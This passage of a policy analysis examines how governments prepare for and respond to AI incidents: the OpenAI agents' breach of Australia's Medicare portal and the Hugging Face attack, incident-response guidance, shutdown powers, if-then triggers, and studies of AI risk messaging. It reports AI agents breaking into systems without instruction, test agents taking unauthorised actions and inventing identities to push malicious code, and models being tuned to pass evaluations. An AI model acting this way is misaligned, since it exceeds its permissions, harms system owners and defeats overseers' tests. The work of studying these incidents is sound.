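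In 2024 Wasil and colleagues had warned of almost exactly this problem in the US government. They worried that a junior official might receive an alarming report and not know who else should see it, or that a senior official might lack the background to understand why it mattered. They proposed a hotline and an emergency unit to get such reports to the right people. Services Australia's staff did have reason to check an unexpected email before alarming the prime minister, and they rated the incident as low in impact. But they based the rating largely on the damage to their own system. Officials can learn little from such a rating about what else an agent has done or whether it is still running, and they depended on OpenAI for those facts.

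### Who could decide, and who could stop it

Wasil and colleagues consider the most dangerous cases to be those in which an AI system is rapidly speeding up the development of its successors. They write that the federal government should respond within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs by halting work on the system, securing its weights and bringing AI and national security experts together. Officials would need a plan in advance that specifies which events trigger it, perhaps with flowcharts and contact details for AI companies and the firms that supply their computing power. By comparison, Services Australia had only begun to triage OpenAI's email when 48 hours had passed.

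It is much less clear who could legally give such an order. Trump's AI Action Plan called for federal work on incident response, but CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, judged that it left open questions about legal authority. Officials would also have little research to guide them, since Gruetzemacher (2026) found very little work on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. He separates containing the system from neutralising the threat, and adds a longer effort to make infrastructure and institutions more resilient.

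Australian officials could protect their own computers, and did so quickly once they had confirmed the flaw. They took the portal offline at 6pm on 15 September, about half an hour after telling the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. But they couldn't order OpenAI to stop an agent or hand over its records. The directorate asked the company's Australian team for more information and helped schedule a call with its security staff in San Francisco for five days later, though Services Australia spoke to OpenAI before then. In July, too, OpenAI had to contain the agents.

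In Britain, some MPs tried to give ministers a stronger power by proposing new clause 12, an amendment that would have let the government direct data centres in the country to shut down, as a last resort, during an AI emergency. ControlAI, the campaign group that had helped Lord Fairfax with his speech on loss of control, advised on the amendment and counts more than ten of the 650 MPs among its supporters. In November 2026 a Commons committee recommended a new regulator with powers to halt dangerous work, which suggests that the amendment had not given the government such a power by then.

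The case for a shutdown power is strongest when an agent has copied itself onto rented computers in Britain and their owner can't or won't switch them off, because the developer's cooperation would then be of little use. But Britain hosts little of the world's AI computing capacity, and the power wouldn't cover an agent running elsewhere. Shutting down a data centre also cuts off its other customers, which might include a hospital. Ministers would probably hesitate to use the power unless they had worked out beforehand which services needed a backup.

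### When the public heard

Hugging Face told the public about the attack before OpenAI knew who was behind it. The Australian government was more cautious. On 18 September, one of the minister's staff saw reports that OpenAI planned to publish incidents within six business days of their being "ready for disclosure", and asked whether this included the Medicare breach. McDonald later said he would seek an agreement that OpenAI wouldn't publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September, two weeks after the email and more than three months after the breach occurred.

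Neither Wasil and colleagues nor Somani and colleagues recommend a procedure for informing the public. A government has some reason to wait, since an early announcement may point attackers to an unfixed flaw. That reason was much weaker after 15 September, when the portal was already offline. Hugging Face's early announcement of an attack also had an unexpected benefit, because the publicity led OpenAI to begin the review in which it found the Medicare breach. If victims wait for a full explanation before announcing an attack, other victims may not know to look for one.

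### The American guidance of October 2026

In May 2026 American officials were still working out how to define an AI incident. At a meeting on 14 May, staff of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) presented their early work under the subtitle "Sketching the Problem Space" (Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*). The working definition at the time covered AI as the victim or target of an incident, according to slides from the same day (Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*). It would include an attacker tampering with a hospital's diagnostic model but not an AI agent breaking into the hospital on its own.

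NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA covered the second case on 16 October, the day after the Super Intelligence Force's first official meeting. In ten "key practices" for organisations that train or evaluate agents, they officially defined a "control incident" as "significant uninstructed actions" by an agent that compromise controls meant to define its task or ensure human oversight. A near miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. According to a legal analysis of the document in National Law Review, the system is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, while the AI is the source in a control incident.

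The Medicare breach was both a control incident for OpenAI, under the October definition, and a cybersecurity incident for Services Australia. The agency at first treated it only as a cybersecurity incident, which helps explain why nobody there thought to call the AI Safety Institute.

The word "uninstructed" excludes anything an adversary told the agent to do. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and an agent follows it, the agencies count the result as instructed, so it isn't primarily a control incident. But investigators often won't know in the first hours whether somebody planted a command, so a company that waits to classify an event before reporting it could lose valuable time.

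The practices run from preparation to reporting, much like China's four phases. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the controls around them. They should give an agent no more access than its task needs and make sure it can't interfere with the systems that monitor it. When something goes wrong, they should automatically stop the affected runs, pause similar agents and preserve the evidence. They should have people verify the key facts, and cross-check them with models from a different family. Before restarting, they should show that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

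Recovery can cause problems that an ordinary software company doesn't face. If an agent misbehaves during training, a careless repair may reinforce the behaviour or teach the model to do the same thing in ways that are harder to detect. The agencies therefore ask developers to design recovery procedures that avoid both.

The guidance would have helped Australia mainly through its section on reporting. It asks companies to notify everyone whose systems an agent has compromised, including third parties that were not the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. It also asks companies to send details of incidents and near misses to NIST's testing centre and the NSA, after meeting any legal duties. Compliance is voluntary, but lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the guidance to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, which could matter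 in a lawsuit. That would give companies some incentive to comply, but mostly after harm had occurred.

### Australia's crisis plans

Australia's national system for emergencies, the Crisis Management Framework, assigns each type of hazard a lead minister and a coordinating agency. The September 2024 revision lists 14 hazards, up from 12, according to ANAO, the national audit office. AI isn't one of them, but in its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government said it would handle AI incidents within the existing framework while it worked out where they belonged.

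Cyber incidents are the closest match. The minister for cyber security leads the response to these under the Department of Home Affairs' *Australian Cyber Response Plan*. The government revised the plan in June 2025 and added a fourth tier for nationally catastrophic incidents, according to The Strategist's *Preparing for cyberattacks is good; preventing them is better* (2025). An incident that officials rated as low in impact would have fallen well below that tier.

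Before the Medicare breach, two policy specialists at the charity Good Ancestors warned that officials would fall back on cyber arrangements in an AI crisis and involve the wrong people. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, they recommended making AI a separate hazard with its own plan. They also recommended establishing working contacts abroad, since the model, the company and the computers may all be outside Australia, and reviewing critical infrastructure law, which doesn't treat frontier AI computing as a distinct source of risk. September's events supported much of this, at least on a small scale.

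Before the breach, the Department of Home Affairs had also warned agencies that frontier AI made old systems and known flaws more dangerous, and had predicted a "vulnerability storm" (Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*). The Medicare portal was one of these old systems. The government ordered departments to urgently review their outdated computers only after the breach, as CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports. Home Affairs' advice had been sound, but agencies had many old systems and no recent example of an AI agent breaking into one.

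Albanese announced the breach and a rapid review on the same day. The *Terms of Reference* from the prime minister's department (PM&C) cite OpenAI's report as the reason for the review and cover reporting duties, escalation within government and whether existing penalties were sufficient. This is a much clearer link between an event and a policy than any in Britain in 2023. But the government was already working on AI standards, so the breach probably affected the timing and strength of the measures more than the decision to have any.

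On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations without publishing the review's findings. Albanese said the recommendations included mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The third recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is more tentative, and is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The fourth is to explore protections for developers that disclose incidents and near misses, which makes sense when the company may be the only one that knows about them. The eighth is to consider a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm.

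Albanese also promised a safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. Companies might have to let independent experts evaluate their models, and to secure those models throughout development, including the stage when both 2026 incidents began. He planned to introduce the legislation in 2027. When reporters asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws, he didn't answer directly.

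### Incidents that cross borders

An Australian law will be hard to enforce against a company whose staff and computers are in California, so governments also need ways to contact each other. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, suggests starting with existing organisations, because they can act before states agree on a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and a United Nations office could write procedures for cross-border incidents.

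The United States and China took a narrower step in September 2026. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Axios reported this that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement.

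Such a channel would be most useful if an agent from one country broke into systems in the other, because an unexplained intrusion can look like a deliberate attack by a rival state. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to trace the attack to its own agents. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing could have used the channel during those four days to ask whether the US government was responsible. American officials could have denied it, but they could not have explained the intrusion until OpenAI traced it and told them.

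## Why so much of the preparation was improvised

Britain and the United States assembled most of their preparations for AI risk in a hurry. At least seven things could explain this. Officials may have been too uncertain about the risk to plan for it, too dependent on developers for access and information, or too short of technical staff. Perhaps no ministry was responsible, a few powerful people made the decisions, or each new government undid the work of the last. Ministers may also have feared losing investment or falling behind other countries.

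Four main cases are too few to decide among seven explanations. But China and the European Union faced the same technology and put AI into standing plans or law, so a cause that was just as strong there can't by itself explain why Britain and the United States improvised. By this test, dependence on developers and fear of losing investment best explain Britain's improvisation, while the lack of a lead agency and the change of president explain more in the United States.

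### Waiting for evidence

Analysts call a situation deeply uncertain when people can't agree on how likely the possible outcomes are, or even on what might cause them. Officials facing this are tempted to wait for full evidence, but CNAS points out that safeguards take time to develop, so a government that waits may have nothing ready when the evidence arrives.

Uncertainty was probably not the main cause, because governments did not consistently take firmer measures as they learned more. The Trump administration's change of course in 2026 partly fits the uncertainty explanation, since it acted within months once models could find software flaws on a large scale. But Biden had imposed a reporting duty on much weaker evidence, and Trump revoked it although nobody had shown that the risk had fallen.

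Britain fits this explanation less well. Sunak said the government needed to understand the technology before legislating. By January 2025 its institute was drafting "capability thresholds", levels of model ability that could trigger stricter regulation, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The institute went on to test many more models, but ministers still didn't introduce the bill they had promised.

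The European negotiators didn't know which models would prove dangerous either, but they chose a rough threshold and let the Commission change it later. Uncertainty is a good reason to make rules revisable, but a much weaker reason to have no rules.

### Access and expertise

A government that depends on developers will tend to ask only for what they are willing to give. In June 2023 Sunak announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had promised Britain "early or priority access" to their models. TIME reports that a small team in Downing Street then had to work out what that meant. Officials asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused. The officials soon realized that a chat interface was enough for the tests, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. Some researchers worried that a developer who could watch the tests might adjust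 a model to pass, so the officials persuaded the companies not to keep logs. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said that it wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, which was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime".

On 8 July 2026, Narayan told Parliament that the institute already received early access to the three companies' recent core models, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had, however, just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

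Dependence explains much less of the improvisation in the United States. The leading companies are American, and the government has shown that it can compel them. Biden required them to submit reports, and Trump's officials temporarily restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models. The EU also relies on American developers, but it made legal duties a condition of selling in its large market. Britain has a smaller market and probably less leverage, though its ministers have never tested it.

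Pay is an obvious obstacle to hiring for all the government AI institutes. Staff below senior leadership at the British institute earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Even so, the institute had about 100 employees by May 2026.

The American centre started with less. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, an academic on loan from Stanford University, at no cost to the government, recalls that Congress never authorised or funded the original US institute, which ran on "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the renamed centre had about $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year loan, and less than a third as many staff as its British counterpart. FedScoop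 reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in January that the centre could "benefit from more resources". In June some lawmakers tried to authorise much more, but a procedural rule capped the sum at $20 million.

Staff shortages can explain why a government tests few models or writes thin plans, but not why it ignores the experts it has. Transformer describes the centre's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but found that their evaluations seemed to have little influence on the decision to restrict Anthropic's models. The EU's enforcement unit is also small, but it has legal powers.

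### Who was in charge

The Commerce Department formally took that decision in June 2026. In practice, Transformer reports, the outcome depended on a struggle among people with influence over the president, including David Sacks, Susie Wiles and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Trump's order that month had split new tasks among three other bodies. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office to two White House officials raised reports that someone had directed the Commerce centre to stop publishing its test results. Seven months earlier, CNAS had recommended making that centre the lead agency for AI risks. This is strong evidence that the lack of a single responsible body mattered in Washington.

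Britain had a milder version of the problem. Its institute is clearly the main office for frontier AI, and its technology chief, Jade Leung, has also advised the prime minister. But the institute studies models and does not decide what developers may do with them. Ministers left that question to many sector regulators or to later legislation. China fits this explanation less well. Several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI, but they could add AI to an existing emergency system.

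Britain started quickly because it relied on a few people. Matt Clifford, an adviser to Sunak, helped design the taskforce in the spring of 2023 and then led negotiations at the Bletchley summit, according to TIME. Sunak lost the 2024 election, but the institute has outlasted two changes of prime minister, which suggests that it did not depend on him and his circle alone.

In the United States, personnel changes did more damage. According to Transformer, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's director in April 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, differs slightly, reporting that the Commerce Department replaced Burns while he was still onboarding. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. MeriTalk adds that the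 head of the centre's parent agency took over temporarily.

Elections also had very different effects, with a change of government doing most harm to measures that a single leader had created by signature. Trump ended Biden's reporting duty on his first day, while Labour kept the Conservatives' institute and, in practice, their reluctance to legislate. The EU elected a new Parliament in 2024 and got a new Commission that December, but neither could discard the AI Act alone, because amending it requires Parliament and the national governments to agree.

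### Investment and the race

All four governments feared falling behind, and this fear probably helped weaken or delay binding rules in Britain, the United States and the EU. China competes with the United States more directly than Britain or the EU does, but it still wrote AI into its emergency plan.

This fear explains weak duties on developers much better than it explains missing emergency plans. A licence or a delayed release can cost a company a lot of money. But a government can name someone to lead in an emergency, run drills and keep an up-to-date list of contacts without slowing anyone's research.

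The fear may also rest on a mistake about how countries win. Jackson (2026), in RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that the first country to develop very advanced AI will gain the benefits and suffer the harm from accidents over many years. A slower country that handles accidents better could end up ahead. His scenarios are hypothetical, though, and a minister who funds resilience today may leave office before it helps anyone.

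Companies face a similar problem. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes resilience as a public good. A firm that slows down or keeps spare capacity bears the cost, while the benefit spreads across society, so each firm has a reason to leave the work to others.

### The case for improvising

Some of the people closest to Britain's AI Security Institute think its informal start was a strength. The institute argued in its *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, that government can keep pace with the technology only "if it can ship fast and iterate". By then it had more than 30 technical researchers, and it had carried out a pre-release test of a frontier model within about a year of ministers announcing money for the taskforce.

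This was roughly what Jack Clark of Anthropic had hoped for. *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (Clark, 2023) proposed a team of about 15 to 20, nearly all engineers and researchers. Clark thought that officials without technical skills would either believe whatever the companies told them or produce documents too vague to use. He advised against government data centres, which he considered slow, and warned that governments had very little time to build their own expertise. When he later compared the institute's speed to a technology startup's, he was praising a body much like the one he had proposed. He also works for a company that the institute tests, and he might have been less enthusiastic about a regulator.

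The institute's results are better evidence of its success than the praise it received. The New York Times reports that it published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model in April 2026. Testers also found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before release, according to CEPA, an American think tank. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that it succeeded through "political will early on, freedom to operate, funding, and attracting top talent". A statutory body could also have had the funding and talent, but Parliament would have needed time to create it, as the EU's slower progress suggests.

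However, a government can silence a body as quickly as it can create one. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed details of its centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation, according to Transformer, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that by September groups on the left and right were asking the administration to release its AI security framework. The British institute has steadier funding, but it often doesn't disclose its findings or whether companies acted on them.

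Informal bodies can make serious mistakes. In late July 2026, the British institute gave AI agents internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions during 122 test runs, according to eWeek. One agent invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and the institute identified no harm. More formal supervision might have caught the danger, though there were few established procedures for such tests.

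Improvising was probably a reasonable way to begin in 2023, but it is harder to defend three years later. Ministers could have kept the institute's hiring methods and technical culture while giving it a legal right to test models, as its leaders expected them to do in 2024.

### What pandemic planning bought

On paper, Britain was much better prepared for a pandemic before 2020 than it is for an AI emergency now. It had a national strategy, stockpiles and years of exercises. Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1 report*, the first findings of the official Covid-19 inquiry, that the country was still ill prepared, although many people at home and abroad had thought it among the best prepared in the world.

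Officials had planned for influenza. Their only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and they virtually abandoned it when they first had to use it. They had no test-and-trace system that they could expand quickly. Hallett called the emergency planning structures "labyrinthine" and found that advisers lacked the freedom to dissent, that ministers didn't question them enough, and that officials had learned too little from past exercises.

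The earlier work still had some value. Officials adapted a draft bill for an influenza pandemic into the emergency law of March 2020. Oxford scientists could design a vaccine quickly partly because they had already worked on one for a related coronavirus. The Vaccine Taskforce, which bought doses and helped to expand production, was itself improvised. In 2023 ministers copied this fast and successful part of the pandemic response for AI, but they had no comparable body of research to draw on. Clark warned that summer that the science of evaluating AI was poorly understood and underdeveloped.

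After Covid-19, Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemics to clarify what each agency should do, run drills and advise the president directly. Wasil suggests in *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* that AI policy could borrow this approach. The office is harder to abolish than a task force because it exists by law. But a president can still neglect it, and the Trump administration reportedly left it almost without staff in 2025.

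Wasil also notes that scientists understand biological threats better than AI, and that AI threats vary more. Even so, Britain's plan for one respiratory virus worked badly against another, so a plan based on cyber incidents, like China's guide for AI services, may be nearly useless against an escaped agent.

Planners can guard against this by rehearsing several different emergencies and changing the plan afterwards. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, the Covid Inquiry wants governments to publish the findings of each pandemic exercise within three months and an action plan within six. The article says the inquiry's main recommendation was a single independent body, established by law, to take responsibility for preparedness across government.

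### Deciding in advance when to act

Under deep uncertainty, planners can look for a policy that works acceptably well in many possible futures. Mengesha contrasts this with "predict-then-act" planning, in which everyone must first agree on a forecast. If they can't agree, nothing happens, and if they agree on a wrong forecast, the plan fails.

One robust approach is to make preparations now and commit to a stronger measure if a named sign appears. Suppose a government is deciding how to treat a new kind of model, and measures its losses in arbitrary units:

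| Policy | Loss if the model is harmless | Loss if the model is dangerous |
|---|---:|---:|
| Restrict it now | 20 | 20 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 |
| Prepare, and restrict it if the sign appears | 5 | 30 |

If $p$ is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected losses are 20 for restricting now, $100p$ for waiting, and

$$5(1-p) + 30p = 5 + 25p$$

for the conditional plan. The conditional plan has the lowest expected loss whenever $p$ is between about 7% and 60%. An official who puts the danger at 10% and a colleague who puts it at 50% can therefore support the same plan without settling their disagreement. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the sign appearing before the harm does. If it appears too late, the government loses as much as it would have by waiting, and has paid for the preparations as well.

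Wasil asked what the US government would do if one of its tests showed that a model could help someone build a new weapon of mass destruction. He expected a rushed reaction, because Biden's order dealt with detecting such a model but barely with responding to it. A commitment made in advance would need to specify what triggers the response, who is responsible for it and what they would do.

Britain could write one for biological weapons, building on the institute's existing trials with novices. Irving told TIME that testers can ask about a harmless virus, because a model that gives detailed advice on it can do the same for a dangerous one. The trigger could be that novices with a new model complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks at least twice as often as novices with only a search engine, and that a second team confirms the result within a week.

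The minister for AI would be responsible, with a named deputy. The institute's scientists would report the result but wouldn't have to decide what followed. Within 48 hours the minister would order the developer to limit the model's advanced biology functions to vetted users, and ask companies that make DNA to tighten their screening. The order would lapse after 60 days unless Parliament renewed it.

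Britain would need a new law before a minister could give that order. The plan would also need a second trigger, because a developer could avoid the first by not submitting its model. The second could impose the same temporary limits if a developer refused the institute access to a model on sale in Britain. "Twice as often" is only a guess at the right threshold. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while a trigger that is too insensitive lets harm build up unnoticed. Officials could first test the threshold on older models to see how often it would have forced them to act.

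Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have their own triggers for stronger safeguards, but each company wrote its policy mainly for itself. Anthropic's policy allows it to lower the required safeguards if a competitor passes a danger threshold without them. This matters because people cooperate less when they can't tell what others will do. In climate change experiments that Mengesha cites, players wanted to avoid a catastrophe but stopped contributing to a common defence when they didn't know exactly where the threshold lay.

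Mengesha therefore proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their if-then plans for the same set of emergencies. Some might have to post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Even a simple registry could expose conflicts before an emergency. A minister might discover, for example, that the data centre she planned to shut down was a hospital's backup.

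## What risk messages do to public belief and willingness to act

A government can write an emergency plan without public attention, but it will also find that plan easier to neglect. Many people who warn about AI therefore try to persuade the public as well as officials. A person who hears a warning may come to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, feel concerned about that risk, rank it above other issues, or act on it, for example by signing a petition or changing their vote. Researchers have fairly good evidence that warnings change beliefs, but less evidence about their effects on concern and priorities, and almost none about their effects on action.

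### Fear, and something to do about it

Most of what researchers know about frightening messages comes from health campaigns. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, pooled 127 articles covering about 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, which is a modest effect. A typical person who got the frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message also described something effective that people could do, and when people had to act only once rather than change a habit for good.

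*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarises the usual explanation, the extended parallel process model. People who see a serious threat, believe that a remedy works and think they can carry it out will try to control the danger. If they see the threat but no usable remedy, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding, playing down or rejecting the message.

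Health researchers still disagree about how well frightening messages work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* recounts critics' view that such messages trigger defensive reactions and succeed only in rare cases. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found stronger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one of the articles checked whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference in tetanus vaccinations between people who saw a frightening flipchart and people who saw a plain one. However, *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* cites a meta-analysis across health topics that did find effects on behaviour.

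A message about extinction that offers no remedy will probably persuade fewer people to act than the average for health warnings suggests, though nobody has measured this directly. A person frightened of tetanus can get a vaccine this week and be safer, whatever anyone else does. But someone frightened of losing control of AI can mostly just press a politician to act, which helps only if many others do the same and the politician listens.

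Speakers who are candid about AI also have to say how uncertain they are. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them run on the BBC News website. Giving a number with a range reduced trust only slightly, while saying vaguely that the number was uncertain reduced it more. A review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice, also from 2020, found that margins of error usually did no harm and sometimes helped, but that news of disagreement among experts tended to make a message less effective. Experts disagree a great deal about AI catastrophe. "Between 1% and 20%" is probably better than "nobody really knows", but van der Bles's experiments used figures such as unemployment rates, which have narrow ranges and are familiar to most people.

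### Changing what people believe

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. All three experiments recruited Americans, and the second also recruited 1,500 Britons.

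Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its present harms, and the third about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the sets would differ in content but not in how alarming the prose was.

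The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also found a rise of 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but Hoes and Gilardi's correction for testing many hypotheses showed that this rise could be due to chance. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few would have appeared true by chance.

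Reading about extinction seems unlikely to make people much less worried about AI's present harms, although a small effect is still possible. In the first experiment, extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points. The best evidence that the headlines distract people comes from the second experiment, where people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The third and largest experiment found an increase of 0.11 points, well within chance.

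People in the third experiment also thought existential harms were much less likely than present ones, no matter which headlines they had read. They rated the two kinds of harm as about equally serious if they happened.

Participants saw only five headlines, a weak substitute for months of news coverage, and answered the questions in the same survey. The experiments also can't show whether newspapers or ministries get distracted. Hoes and Gilardi recorded whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article doesn't report the result, so it offers evidence about beliefs but not action.

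A longer argument might change beliefs more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised common objections. The audience asked questions afterward.

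About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this overstates the change, because 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. Using the midpoint of each range, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

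Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it, but ten people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

The study had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they felt they should after an hour of argument, and the survey can't separate this from real persuasion. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about human extinction, and 93% of them already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which didn't ask respondents to assume unimpeded development, the median estimate was 5%. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, which is a reason to want an independent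 replication, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys opinion on AI, found much smaller changes when it showed about 570 people arguments about existential risk. Their estimates of the risk rose by 1.3% on average, according to PulseAugur's automated summary, *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. When the arguments came with counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments, but Soares answered them.

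### Which messages people say would move them

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested what might get people to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

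They used a best-worst method known as MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question displayed four of the messages at random, and the person picked the most compelling and the least compelling. That makes $15 \times 4 = 60$ places for 18 messages, so each person saw each message about 3.3 times. Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times. The simplest way to score a message is

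$$s = \frac{B - W}{N}$$

where $B$ is the number of times people picked it as most compelling, $W$ is the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and $N$ is the number of times they saw it. If a message appeared 3,500 times and people picked it as best 1,200 times and worst 700 times, it would score about 0.14. If people picked at random, it would score about zero.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of six.

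This ranking is useful, but it only shows how the messages compare with each other. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores of all 18 messages must average about zero. Even if every message made people much more likely to contact their representatives, one would still come last. The test therefore can't show whether extinction messages do nothing or work almost as well as messages about jobs.

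Each theme's average also comes from only three sentences. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one sentence, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme would have averaged about zero. A better-written sentence about extinction might have raised that theme's average, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that the choice of theme generally mattered more than the wording.

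Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are also a catastrophic risk, did moderately well, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The low score for existential risk is therefore evidence against leading with extinction, but much weaker evidence against mentioning catastrophe at all.

Participants in the test said which message would be most likely to move them, but none of them signed or sent anything, and people are not very good at predicting what will move them. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues heard that participants cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected their own job to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that scored highest may therefore not produce the most petitions.

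The four authors work in campaigning and advocacy, at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They openly argue for mobilising the public around everyday harms, hoping that the resulting laws will also reduce catastrophic risk. Their results support this strategy, and the evidence reviewed here includes no attempt by an independent group to reproduce them.

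Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers outside their experience. They concede that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a counterexample because it did affect public opinion. They answer that viewers had already seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, warnings about AI should work better once people can picture a real incident.

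### What a real incident added

Such an incident came nine months after the message test, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the American research firm held in late July and in August, with separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part.

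In July, Engagious used a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the firm replaced those warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, many were horrified, and the catastrophic risks no longer sounded like fearmongering to them. The firm concluded that it had needed a real example of harm to make those risks plausible.

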